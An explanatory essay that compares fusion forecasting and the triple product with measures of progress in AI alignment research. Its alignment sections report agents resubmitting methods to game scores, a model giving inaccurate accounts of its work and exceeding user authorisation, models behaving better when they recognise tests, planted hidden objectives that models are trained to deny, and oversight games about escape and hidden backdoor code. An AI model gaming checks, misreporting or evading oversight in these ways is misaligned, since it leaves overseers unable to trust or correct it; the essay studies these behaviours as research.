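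The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Inertial Fusion Energy* suggests starting with a single laser module that fires at dummy targets at a plant's full rate. A larger facility would then fire at D-T targets with a full plant's energy, slowly at first and later at up to about a tenth of a plant's rate. The inertial pilot facility in the EU's fusion plan could do some of this work in the early 2030s if member states pay for it.

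### Why gain is a poor guide to the rest

Gain depends on the state of the plasma for a few seconds in a tokamak, or less than a billionth of a second in a laser capsule, so one good shot is enough to prove that a machine can reach a given gain. Wall life depends on all the neutrons that have struck the wall over several years, and the breeding ratio depends on the materials and layout of the blanket. Doubling a machine's gain gives no information about either. In Whyte and colleagues' model, ten quantities determine whether a plant makes money, and gain affects only one of them, the plant's overall efficiency.

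Some ways of raising the gain, such as using stronger magnets, make the other problems harder. A machine with SPARC's field and ITER's power would cost less to build than ITER, but it would have only a ninth of the wall area. A wall of the same material would therefore wear out nine times as fast and have to be replaced far more often.

Gain has still affected how soon engineers can study these problems together. They can test wall materials, blankets and target injection in separate facilities without any fusion gain, and more money for those facilities would have brought results sooner. But to study how a blanket, wall and divertor work together under full heat and neutron bombardment, engineers need a plasma that sustains high fusion power for a long time, and no machine has yet produced one.

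## What the fusion cases have in common and where they differ

Each of the eight cases began with a prediction, and most of the outcomes are now clear. The table's last column concerns the measure researchers relied on at the time, such as a neutron count, a confinement time or a simulated yield.

| Case | Prediction | Result | Cause of the gap | Was the gap visible beforehand in the measure then in use? |
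|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, 1958 | At least some neutrons thermonuclear | At least 95 per cent were not | Misread neutron count and temperature | No, though Lawson's criterion put even the claimed result far from a reactor |
| Model C, 1961 | Slow leak caused by collisions | Leak at about Bohm's rate | Turbulence, thin plasma | Partly. The smaller B-3 had already leaked badly |
| US plan, 1976 | Demonstration plant in 1998 on the aggressive budget | No plant | 30 per cent of the money, worse confinement under strong heating | No. Heating was still too weak to show the problem |
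| TFTR, JET, JT-60U | Gain of about 1 | Highest measured gain 0.64 | Instabilities, worse confinement under strong heating | Partly. The triple product showed how close they were, but not what would stop them |
| ITER's size | Gain of 10 | Unknown until after 2039 | – | The stated uncertainty already allows a gain of about 4 |
| ITER's construction | Start in 2016 | Start now due in 2034 | Faulty parts, management, licensing | No. Physics measures do not cover construction |
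| National Ignition Facility (NIF) | Ignition in 2010 | Ignition in 2021, breakeven in 2022 | Simulations underestimated instabilities | No. Nobody had data from implosions on that scale |
| Private companies | Electricity from 2028 or the early 2030s | Test machines late, no gain of 1 yet | Too early to tell | Outsiders can check CFS's case but not Helion's |

### Predicted dates since 1955

People were forecasting the first fusion power plant before the first tokamak was built. A commemorative booklet by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2008), collects statements from the Geneva conferences of 1955 and 1958. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a forecast from February 1968. Post (1971), a self-described optimist, drew up a timetable in *Fusion*. Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* gives the date that a US government panel recommended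 in 1990, and BBC News' *Fusion energy pushed back beyond 2050* reports a European date.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha, president of the first Geneva conference | 1975 | 20 |
| 1958 | Peter Thonemann and John Cockcroft | After 1978 | More than 20 |
| 1958 | Edward Teller | After 2000 | More than 42 |
| 1968 | Science News | By 1998 | Up to 30 |
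| 1971 | Richard Post | 1980s | 9 to 18 |
| 1976 | US plan, aggressive path | 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act | About 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | US Fusion Policy Advisory Committee | 2025 | 35 |
| 2017 | European roadmap | After 2050 | More than 33 |
| 2026 | 71 per cent of companies in an industry survey | 2030s | 4 to 13 |

Every forecast date up to 2025 has passed without a power plant. The two forecasts from 1958 have held up, but both gave lower limits rather than dates. Teller's was much more cautious than the other. He expected radiation to change the properties of a reactor's materials and thought that this and other difficulties, which had little to do with plasma, would make the energy too expensive. Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the 1958 conference, told the IAEA that Teller probably understood the task best because he had worked on other major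 nuclear projects.

Bhabha reasoned from fission, which had gone from the first reactor to an established technology in less than 15 years. Time's *The Atomic Future* reports that some scientists found him highly optimistic and that he called his forecast conservative. He kept to it in 1958, when reporters asked how long fusion would now take and he answered "twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems. The wait he predicted shrank as time passed, as it should in a sound forecast, but he was still wrong. An IAEA article defends him on the grounds that tokamaks confined a 1 keV plasma within 20 years. This defense is generous, because a plasma at 1 keV radiates more energy than fusion can return to it.

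Hintz recalls that fusion scientists gave such numbers because journalists would not accept "we don't know". They said "20 years or more" because nobody could predict what would happen over so long a period. Looking back, he thought it might have been a mistake to give numbers at all, since nobody in 1958 knew which way of confining a plasma was best.

Some later dates were conditional. Post assumed that the next five years of confinement research would go well and that budgets would grow. The US budget grew for some years but fell steeply in the 1980s, when he had expected the first applications. The 1990 committee assumed that the government would build a compact ignition machine and raise the budget from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Dean reports that the machine was never built and that the 1996 budget was $244 million.

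Between 1976 and 1990, the American target date slipped 27 years, from 1998 to 2025. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, regards this as typical. In his 60 years around plasma physics, he has heard that the reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away when it was 20 years old, and so on. By that rule, the expected date slips two years for every year that passes. The American target moved at almost exactly that rate over those 14 years, but the longer record fits less well. In 1980, when the research was about 30 years old, Congress put the plant 20 years away. Now, after about 75 years of research, most private companies put it no more than 13 years away.

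### Is fusion always 30 years away?

The joke that fusion is always 30 years away appeared in print in 1990, when the physicist Robert Park added that it now seemed to be 60 years away (Popik, *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*). Researchers can test this claim. If it were true, the expected wait would never fall, whereas it would fall by one year per calendar year if forecasters had the correct date and kept to it.

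Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected statements from 45 texts published between 1986 and 2022. They separated the estimates for a demonstration plant from those for a commercial plant and fitted a straight line to each group. The ranges in the table are calculated from their published slopes, measures of fit and number of estimates.

| | Demonstration plant | Commercial plant |
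|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 23 | 26 |
| Change in the wait per calendar year | −0.25 years | −0.43 years |
| 95 per cent range | −0.66 to +0.15 | −1.06 to +0.19 |
| p value | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Neither slope is statistically significant. If the wait for a demonstration plant had not been changing, random scatter would still produce a slope at least this steep about 21 per cent of the time. The demonstration estimates are therefore compatible with the joke, but not with a correct and stable date. The commercial estimates are too scattered to rule out either.

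If the slopes are accurate, the expected date of a demonstration plant has slipped by about nine months a year and that of a commercial plant by about seven. If extended, the lines would reach zero years remaining in about 2105 for a demonstration plant and 2100 for a commercial one. A commercial plant can't come before the demonstration plant, so the lines are no use as forecasts.

The paper also contradicts itself about the slopes. One sentence gives −0.43 for the demonstration plant and −0.25 for the commercial one, but the table reverses them. The table must be right, because its slopes and intercepts give waits in 2022 of about 21 years for a demonstration plant and 33 for a commercial one, while swapping the slopes gives impossible values.

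A more serious problem is that Takeda and colleagues counted the joke itself as a forecast. About a dozen of the quotations are versions of it, including 11 of the 26 commercial estimates. One comes from a 2011 book that aimed "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", and they recorded it as a forecast of 50 years. They argue that authors who repeat the joke probably share the sentiment, but this author plainly didn't. Without the 11 jokes, the estimated wait for commercial fusion falls faster, by about 0.6 years per year, but only 15 estimates remain and the slope is still not significant (p ≈ 0.23).

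Some of the other entries are not power-plant forecasts either. A 2020 text gives 2035, then ITER's date for D-T operation, as the earliest scheduled date for a burning plasma. The paper counts this as a demonstration plant 15 years away, although ITER will not generate electricity.

Takeda and colleagues also fitted curves, which are statistically significant (p = 0.017 and 0.004). In these curves, the expected wait rose until 2006 for a demonstration plant and until 2001 for a commercial one, and then fell. Takeda and colleagues conclude from the demonstration curve that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking".

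| Year | Wait on the demonstration curve | Implied date of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The implied date slipped by 29 years over the first two decades and then held steady for the third. That third decade is the best evidence against the joke, because the wait fell by one year per year. But a stable date can still be wrong, as Bhabha's was. The wait in 1992 was only 1.5 years longer than in 2022, and the date it implied, 2011, passed without a plant. Over the full 30 years, the wait stayed nearly constant, as in the joke.

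The paper gives reasonable evidence that fusion researchers became more optimistic after about 2006. It does not show that their forecasts became more accurate, and some of the recent optimism comes from companies that need to attract investors. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not systematic and that such statements often reflect bias and opinion.

### Difficulties that appeared only in new conditions

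The most serious physics problems usually appeared when a machine reached conditions that nobody had tested. In 1971 Post wrote that physicists had a good understanding of the instabilities behind earlier failures and effective ways of dealing with them. About ten years later, experimenters heated tokamaks much more strongly and found that confinement got worse. NIF's designers also knew about the instabilities that spoiled their first implosions, but not how much damage those instabilities would do at the new scale.

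New conditions also brought good surprises. T-3 held its heat far better than most physicists expected, and nobody had foreseen H-mode. Forecasts about untested conditions can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and the 1976 plan sensibly allowed for both.

Predictions were much more reliable within the range that experimenters had already explored. JET's team closely predicted how much more fusion power D-T fuel would produce than deuterium alone, and NIF's forecasters came fairly close to the yield of the December 2022 shot. By contrast, the forecasts for NIF's first campaign had relied on experiments with lasers that had a small fraction of NIF's energy.

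ITER is an intermediate case. The step from JET to ITER is much smaller than the step from earlier lasers to NIF, but it still goes beyond the tested range.

### What lay beyond each threshold

Reaching a threshold often drew attention to requirements that the threshold did not cover. Physics Today's *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* (1984) uses "Lawson criterion" to mean the minimum product of density and confinement time for net power, which it gives as 6 × 10¹⁹ in the units used here. Alcator C reached about 8 × 10¹⁹, but its nuclei were at only 1.5 keV, too cold for the plasma to ignite at any confinement time. Lawson's obituary, *Fusion Pioneer John Lawson Passes, Age 84* (2008), reported that still no experiment had reached the required product at the required temperature.

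NIF's breakeven in 2022 similarly shifted attention to the laser's efficiency, firing rate and targets. Hirsch (2017), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for practical fusion power*, argues that researchers should have faced such questions much earlier. Hirsch, who started the planning for the 1976 US programme, says they pursued the necessary condition, a large energy gain, and mostly ignored whether their machines would be practical. He cites a 1994 Electric Power Research Institute panel, which said that a practical plant also needs attractive economics, simple regulation and public acceptance. According to a study from the same year, an early version of ITER had a core over 60 times heavier than that of a comparably powerful fission reactor.

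Hirsch makes a good case that a high gain can distract from a design's other weaknesses. But his charge of neglect is too broad, because the US government started building a facility to test wall materials and stopped when money ran short. His preferred fuel, hydrogen and boron, produces no neutrons directly and would avoid much of the radioactivity. But by his own account its physics is significantly harder, which would make the necessary condition harder to meet.

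### Why the predictions failed for different reasons

These cases involved different kinds of optimism. At ZETA the evidence was false, and better measurements corrected it within four months. The American plan of 1976 made its dates conditional on money that never arrived. Nobody built the next machines, which could have tested the planners' physics, so the lack of a plant in 1998 is little evidence of how well they understood plasma.

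ITER's construction was late because of poor management, licensing and faulty components, including vessel sectors that did not fit together. Better plasma theory would not have solved these problems. NIF, by contrast, was built and worked as a laser, but the simulations of its targets were wrong. Its first full shots in 2011 and 2012 quickly showed that the targets performed worse than predicted, and researchers then spent a decade finding and fixing the causes.

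These differences affect what could have helped in each case. A directional neutron test before the announcement would have prevented Harwell's mistake, and a larger safety margin might have helped NIF. Neither would have protected the American programme from budget cuts. Statistics on predicted dates, such as Takeda and colleagues', can't separate these causes, because a date slips in the same way whether the problem is with the physics, the funding or the welding.

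### What made the triple product informative

The triple product was a far better guide to progress in plasma physics than neutron counts or target dates, although it did not predict when a power plant would be built. It had four useful properties.

Lawson worked out his criteria in 1955, using only reaction rates and an energy balance, when the best plasmas were millions of times short of ignition. Nobody could later lower this threshold to fit a disappointing result, whereas Helion lowered its own target by replacing "net electricity" with "electricity from fusion". Researchers have since refined the threshold, and Wurzel and Hsu tripled it for laser capsules. That correction is large for a capsule close to ignition but trivial compared with how far ZETA was from the threshold.

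Experimenters can measure density, temperature and confinement time without relying on the fusion output. They can therefore track progress in machines that produce almost no fusion, and outsiders can check the measurements. The British team that went to Moscow confirmed T-3's electron temperature with its own instrument. At ZETA, the main support for the claimed temperature was that it could explain the neutrons, whose origin was in dispute.

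The same quantity applies to very different designs. Wurzel and Hsu point out that Lawson's analysis did not specify how the plasma was confined, so they could put pinches, stellarators, tokamaks and laser capsules on one chart. The comparison still needs common rules, particularly for calculating confinement time. They also mention the Sheffield parameter, which adjusts the triple product for how much plasma pressure a machine holds with a given magnetic field. Stronger fields cost more, so this parameter comes closer to measuring whether a design is economical, but it works only for magnetic machines.

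Finally, a high enough triple product is necessary for ignition but not sufficient for a power plant. A low value is very informative because no success with blankets, walls or costs can make up for it. This rule assumes that the fuel's particles have the random speeds of a hot gas. Some designs use beams of fast nuclei instead, but Wurzel and Hsu note that such nuclei typically slow down much faster than they fuse, which makes a gain above 1 inherently difficult.

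A high value shows only that a machine has come close to meeting one requirement, at a temperature that has to be checked separately. It doesn't indicate when the other requirements will be met. Even for ignition, extrapolating the tokamak record in 1995 would have wrongly predicted success by about 2001.

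## Measures of progress in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of it concerns language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then train further to behave as they want. The number of alignment papers shows how much work researchers are doing, but not whether the models are getting better, and a paper may report that a method failed. The label "safety research" is also unreliable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) says that work often gets this label because a safety team released it, because a company wants to look responsible, or because the label helps with a grant application.

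Alignment researchers have to measure progress by testing models and methods directly. They score models on safety benchmarks, measure how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones, try to find or fix known failures, and count how often models misbehave in tests. These measures may not show how much work is left.

### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A safety benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, meant to measure a property such as honesty or resistance to misuse. A model's score may rise only because the model has become better at answering questions of any kind. Ren and colleagues called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and they measured which benchmarks were open to it.

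Each of 26 chat models first received a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is a weighted sum of the 12 results, with weights chosen to make the models' scores differ as much as possible, and it captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. Spearman's correlation then measured how closely the models' ranking on capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differed only in the order of the top two, the correlation would be 0.9.

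In this table a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 0.33 |
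| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to prevent refusal | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table measure little that a capability benchmark doesn't. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model. Sycophancy got worse in more capable models, so reducing it would be better evidence that a developer had made a model safer.

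A benchmark's results can depend as much on the scoring formula as on the questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and its stated confidence is always 90 per cent, while for another model both figures are 60 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a formula that measures only calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

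A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere even if the property is important. The figures are also dated, because the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

Later benchmarks have tried to separate safety from capability. Ren and several of the same researchers released MASK in 2025 to distinguish honesty from accuracy, since a model can be wrong without lying. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) names MASK as a public benchmark for deception.

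### Weak supervisors and strong models

Developers align today's models partly by having people judge their answers. This works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but a future model might write a million lines of code that nobody can check. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

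They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. The "performance gap recovered" is

(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model).

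If the small model scores 60 per cent, the large model trained on the small model's labels scores 75 and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90, the gap recovered is 15 of the 30 points, or 50 per cent. If the large model had copied its supervisor, including its mistakes, the figure would be zero.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 | Typically about half |
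| Language tasks, smallest supervisor and largest student | About 25 per cent, or nearly 80 with an added confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40 per cent when the two models are close in size |
| Predicting which answers people prefer | About 10 per cent |

The confidence term, added to the training objective, makes the large model more likely to keep its own predictions when they disagree with the labels. It greatly improved results on most language tasks, but no method worked on every task. The lowest figure comes from predicting human preferences, the task closest to real alignment training, since developers use such predictions to train models like ChatGPT.

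Researchers still use the same formula, for example in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), but the results do not extrapolate easily to models far beyond human ability. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovers steadily less of the gap as the supervisor gets weaker relative to the student's best performance. Burns and colleagues found that a larger student recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less in chess.

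Theory also points to limits. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds showing that the student's errors depend on the supervisor's, and warns that too much training on weak labels can make the student worse. Burns and colleagues had already found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data.

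The experiment may also be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had already learned from text written by people who could do the tasks, so its knowledge may have been easier to bring out than a superhuman model's would be. Future models may also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. Calculating the gap recovered also requires a model trained on correct answers, and nobody would have those answers for tasks that no human can evaluate.

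### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful supervision changes as the supervised system gets stronger. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or detect a "Houdini". They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

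A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should therefore win one game in 11. Each model had a Guard rating and a Houdini rating for each game, plus a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The team fitted lines showing how skill in each role changed with the general rating.

They then used the lines to study oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Five stages with a 90 per cent chance each would all succeed only 59 per cent of the time. But adding stages also makes each step smaller and easier, so the team calculated the best number of stages for each game.

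| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success with a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Oversight appears to work far better in Debate than in the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Oversight generally succeeded less often as the capability gap widened between the overseer (the Guard) and the model it oversees (the Houdini). The games differed most in which side benefited from greater capability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more, mainly because more of their code worked.

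These percentages are projections from fitted lines, since the team tested single stages but never a whole chain. The Houdinis were also told to act as adversaries, and a model that really had other aims might behave differently. Some of the improvement in Debate may come from ordinary capability, because a better judge may know more of the answers. Two of the question sets were TruthfulQA and QuALITY, on which Ren and colleagues found that more capable models score higher anyway.

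### Searching for planted failures

Researchers can test detection methods by training a failure into a model and asking people who don't know what the failure is to find it. In 2025, teams of people searched a model for a hidden objective in auditing games of this kind. The researchers who set up such a game know the right answer, which is rare in alignment research, but results from one model are weak evidence of how well the same methods would work on others.

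For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team also used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each test model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each set of tools had 896 runs, 16 per test model. With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used an additional model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped less.

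The success rate depends heavily on how the team planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and most of the benefit disappeared when the team used the stronger of its two methods for stopping a model from admitting the behaviour. The success rate also depends on the behaviour itself. With conversation alone, the investigator found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64.

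The average therefore depends on the mix of behaviours. Real misalignment would arise without anyone choosing how to plant it, so it is unclear which of these figures would apply. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because in practice someone would have to work out which of the ten was right.

### Fixing known failures

Chen and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could find ways to fix ten well-known failures in AI models, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and saw the score before trying again.

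The score is the share of the gap between a model's starting result and a perfect result that the method closes. A method that raises a model from 40 to 70 per cent on a benchmark closes half the gap. This resembles the performance gap recovered, except that the upper limit is a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the team combined their scores with a geometric mean. Scores of 60, 40 and 0 per cent would have an ordinary average of 33 but a geometric mean of zero, so agents could not neglect any benchmark.

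The setup also guards against safetywashing. The agents had to improve a fixed model without copying a stronger one, so a higher score could not come from a larger model. The team rejected methods that significantly reduced general capability and hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method improved the result on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly every failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through multi-turn conversations. But the improvement could be partial. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

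To compare the agents with humans, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. A fairer test would let both sides experiment and would account for cost, which favours the agents. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, plus computing time for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

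The agents sometimes tried to exploit the scoring. The team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating and excluded them. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is weaker evidence than the hidden benchmarks, because the agents were optimising for Petri scores and the released model's training covered much more than these ten failures.

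The method works only for failures that someone has already identified and learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks whose results are hard to judge. Agents could make systematic mistakes on these tasks that neither they nor humans notice, leaving developers confident in a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such work. They suggest training a model to predict new failures so that researchers can build benchmarks before those failures appear.

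### Misbehaviour rates and evaluation awareness

The most direct measure is how often a model misbehaves in tests, for example by lying about its work or acting without permission. A falling rate indicates progress only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. It may not, because many models can recognise tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of tests overall, but recognises 80 per cent of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it does not recognise. If it misbehaves at that rate in ordinary use, it will do so five times as often as the overall test result suggests. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model may misbehave because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

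Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the share of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These remarks give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

Li and colleagues instead asked 12 models directly about the origin of 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions per record. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the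 three commercial families.

The choice of questions changed a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the spread between the best and worst models. The answers also depended on which model had produced the records of real use, since all the models rated Claude's records as more natural than those of its competitors. The team corrected for both effects.

The scores also measure only whether models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Other experiments suggest that recognition affects behaviour. Li and colleagues list several in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour changed.

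A lower misbehaviour rate can therefore mean better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Researchers can partly separate these by also measuring how often models recognise tests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased evaluation awareness, even if it improved the safety score.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these problems, a developer has stopped a release because of test results. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.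 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on communicating what it had done.

The same tests also showed an improvement in "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results may be connected, because a model that persists through obstacles is also more likely to push past a limit it should respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain said it was difficult to find the right balance.

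The new model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within its limits, so OpenAI's tests measured something other than general capability. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, showed a similar pattern. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Evaluation awareness makes a bad result like this somewhat easier to act on than a good one. If GPT-6.1 Astra recognised some of the tests and behaved better in them, its behaviour in ordinary use would be even worse than OpenAI measured. It could instead have behaved worse because it recognised a simulation, but a developer deciding on a release can reasonably be cautious about assuming that.

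The press reports give neither the misbehaviour rates nor the level OpenAI required, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to the next one. Digital Trends reports that the company will investigate what caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model. If it uses the same tests to guide that work, a better score will be harder to interpret, because the new version may have learned to do well on those tests in particular.

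## Whether alignment has an equivalent of the Lawson criterion

Lawson calculated his criterion from physics, and alignment researchers have nothing comparable. OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. A developer can choose how much risk to accept, but nobody can yet calculate which test results would show that a more capable future model stays within that limit.

### Alignment's measures beside the triple product

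| Measure | Can anyone calculate the required value in advance? | Can outsiders measure it before the final goal? | Does it apply to different systems? | Does a bad value rule out success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple product | Yes | Yes, with their own instruments | Yes, with common rules | Yes |
| Safety benchmark scores | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the property is essential |
| Gap recovered by a weak supervisor | No | Only on tasks with known answers | Only on the same tasks | No, another method may work |
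| Success of oversight in games | No | Yes | Within one game | No, other oversight may work |
| Planted failures found | No | Yes | Depends on how researchers plant them | No, the tools may be at fault |
| Share of a known failure fixed | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for that failure |
| Misbehaviour rate | No, developers have to choose it | Yes, but models can recognise tests | With the same tests | Usually |

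### A required value, calculated in advance

Most alignment scores have a maximum but no required value. A model that recovers 80 per cent of the performance gap has learned more from its weak supervisor than one that recovers 50 per cent. Whether 80 per cent is enough depends on which mistakes remain, which the score does not show.

The lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to their oversight games come closer to a Lawson criterion. A developer could choose an acceptable success rate, then use the lines to find the largest capability gap at which a weaker model can supervise a stronger one that reliably. ITER's designers used their confinement law in a similar way, but they could also calculate from an energy balance how much confinement a gain of 10 requires. Oversight researchers have a rough scaling law but no equivalent of the energy balance.

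Lawson also had to judge how much of its heat a power plant could reuse. Physics then determined the temperature, density and confinement time the plant would need. Alignment researchers can make a judgement of this kind, but they cannot yet derive comparable requirements from it.

Suppose a developer decides that a model doing a million tasks a day may cause at most one serious incident a year. The tolerable failure rate is then one in 365 million tasks, which can be calculated before the model is built. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent only when n exceeds about 3/p. The developer would therefore need about 1.1 billion tests without a failure to confirm that the model meets the target. Ten thousand clean tests would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 incidents a day.

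In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer writes that some failures may be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. Failures therefore get harder to count as a model gets safer. Tokamak researchers didn't have this problem, because they could calculate the triple product from the same three quantities for both T-3 and TFTR, even though TFTR's was 40,000 times higher.

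### Measurements that outsiders can check

A language model may in some sense recognise a test and behave better during it, so even an independent tester with independent tests can get a misleading result. The Culham team did not have this problem when it measured T-3's plasma with a laser, because a plasma cannot recognise that it is being measured.

Outside checks have begun all the same. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

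- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
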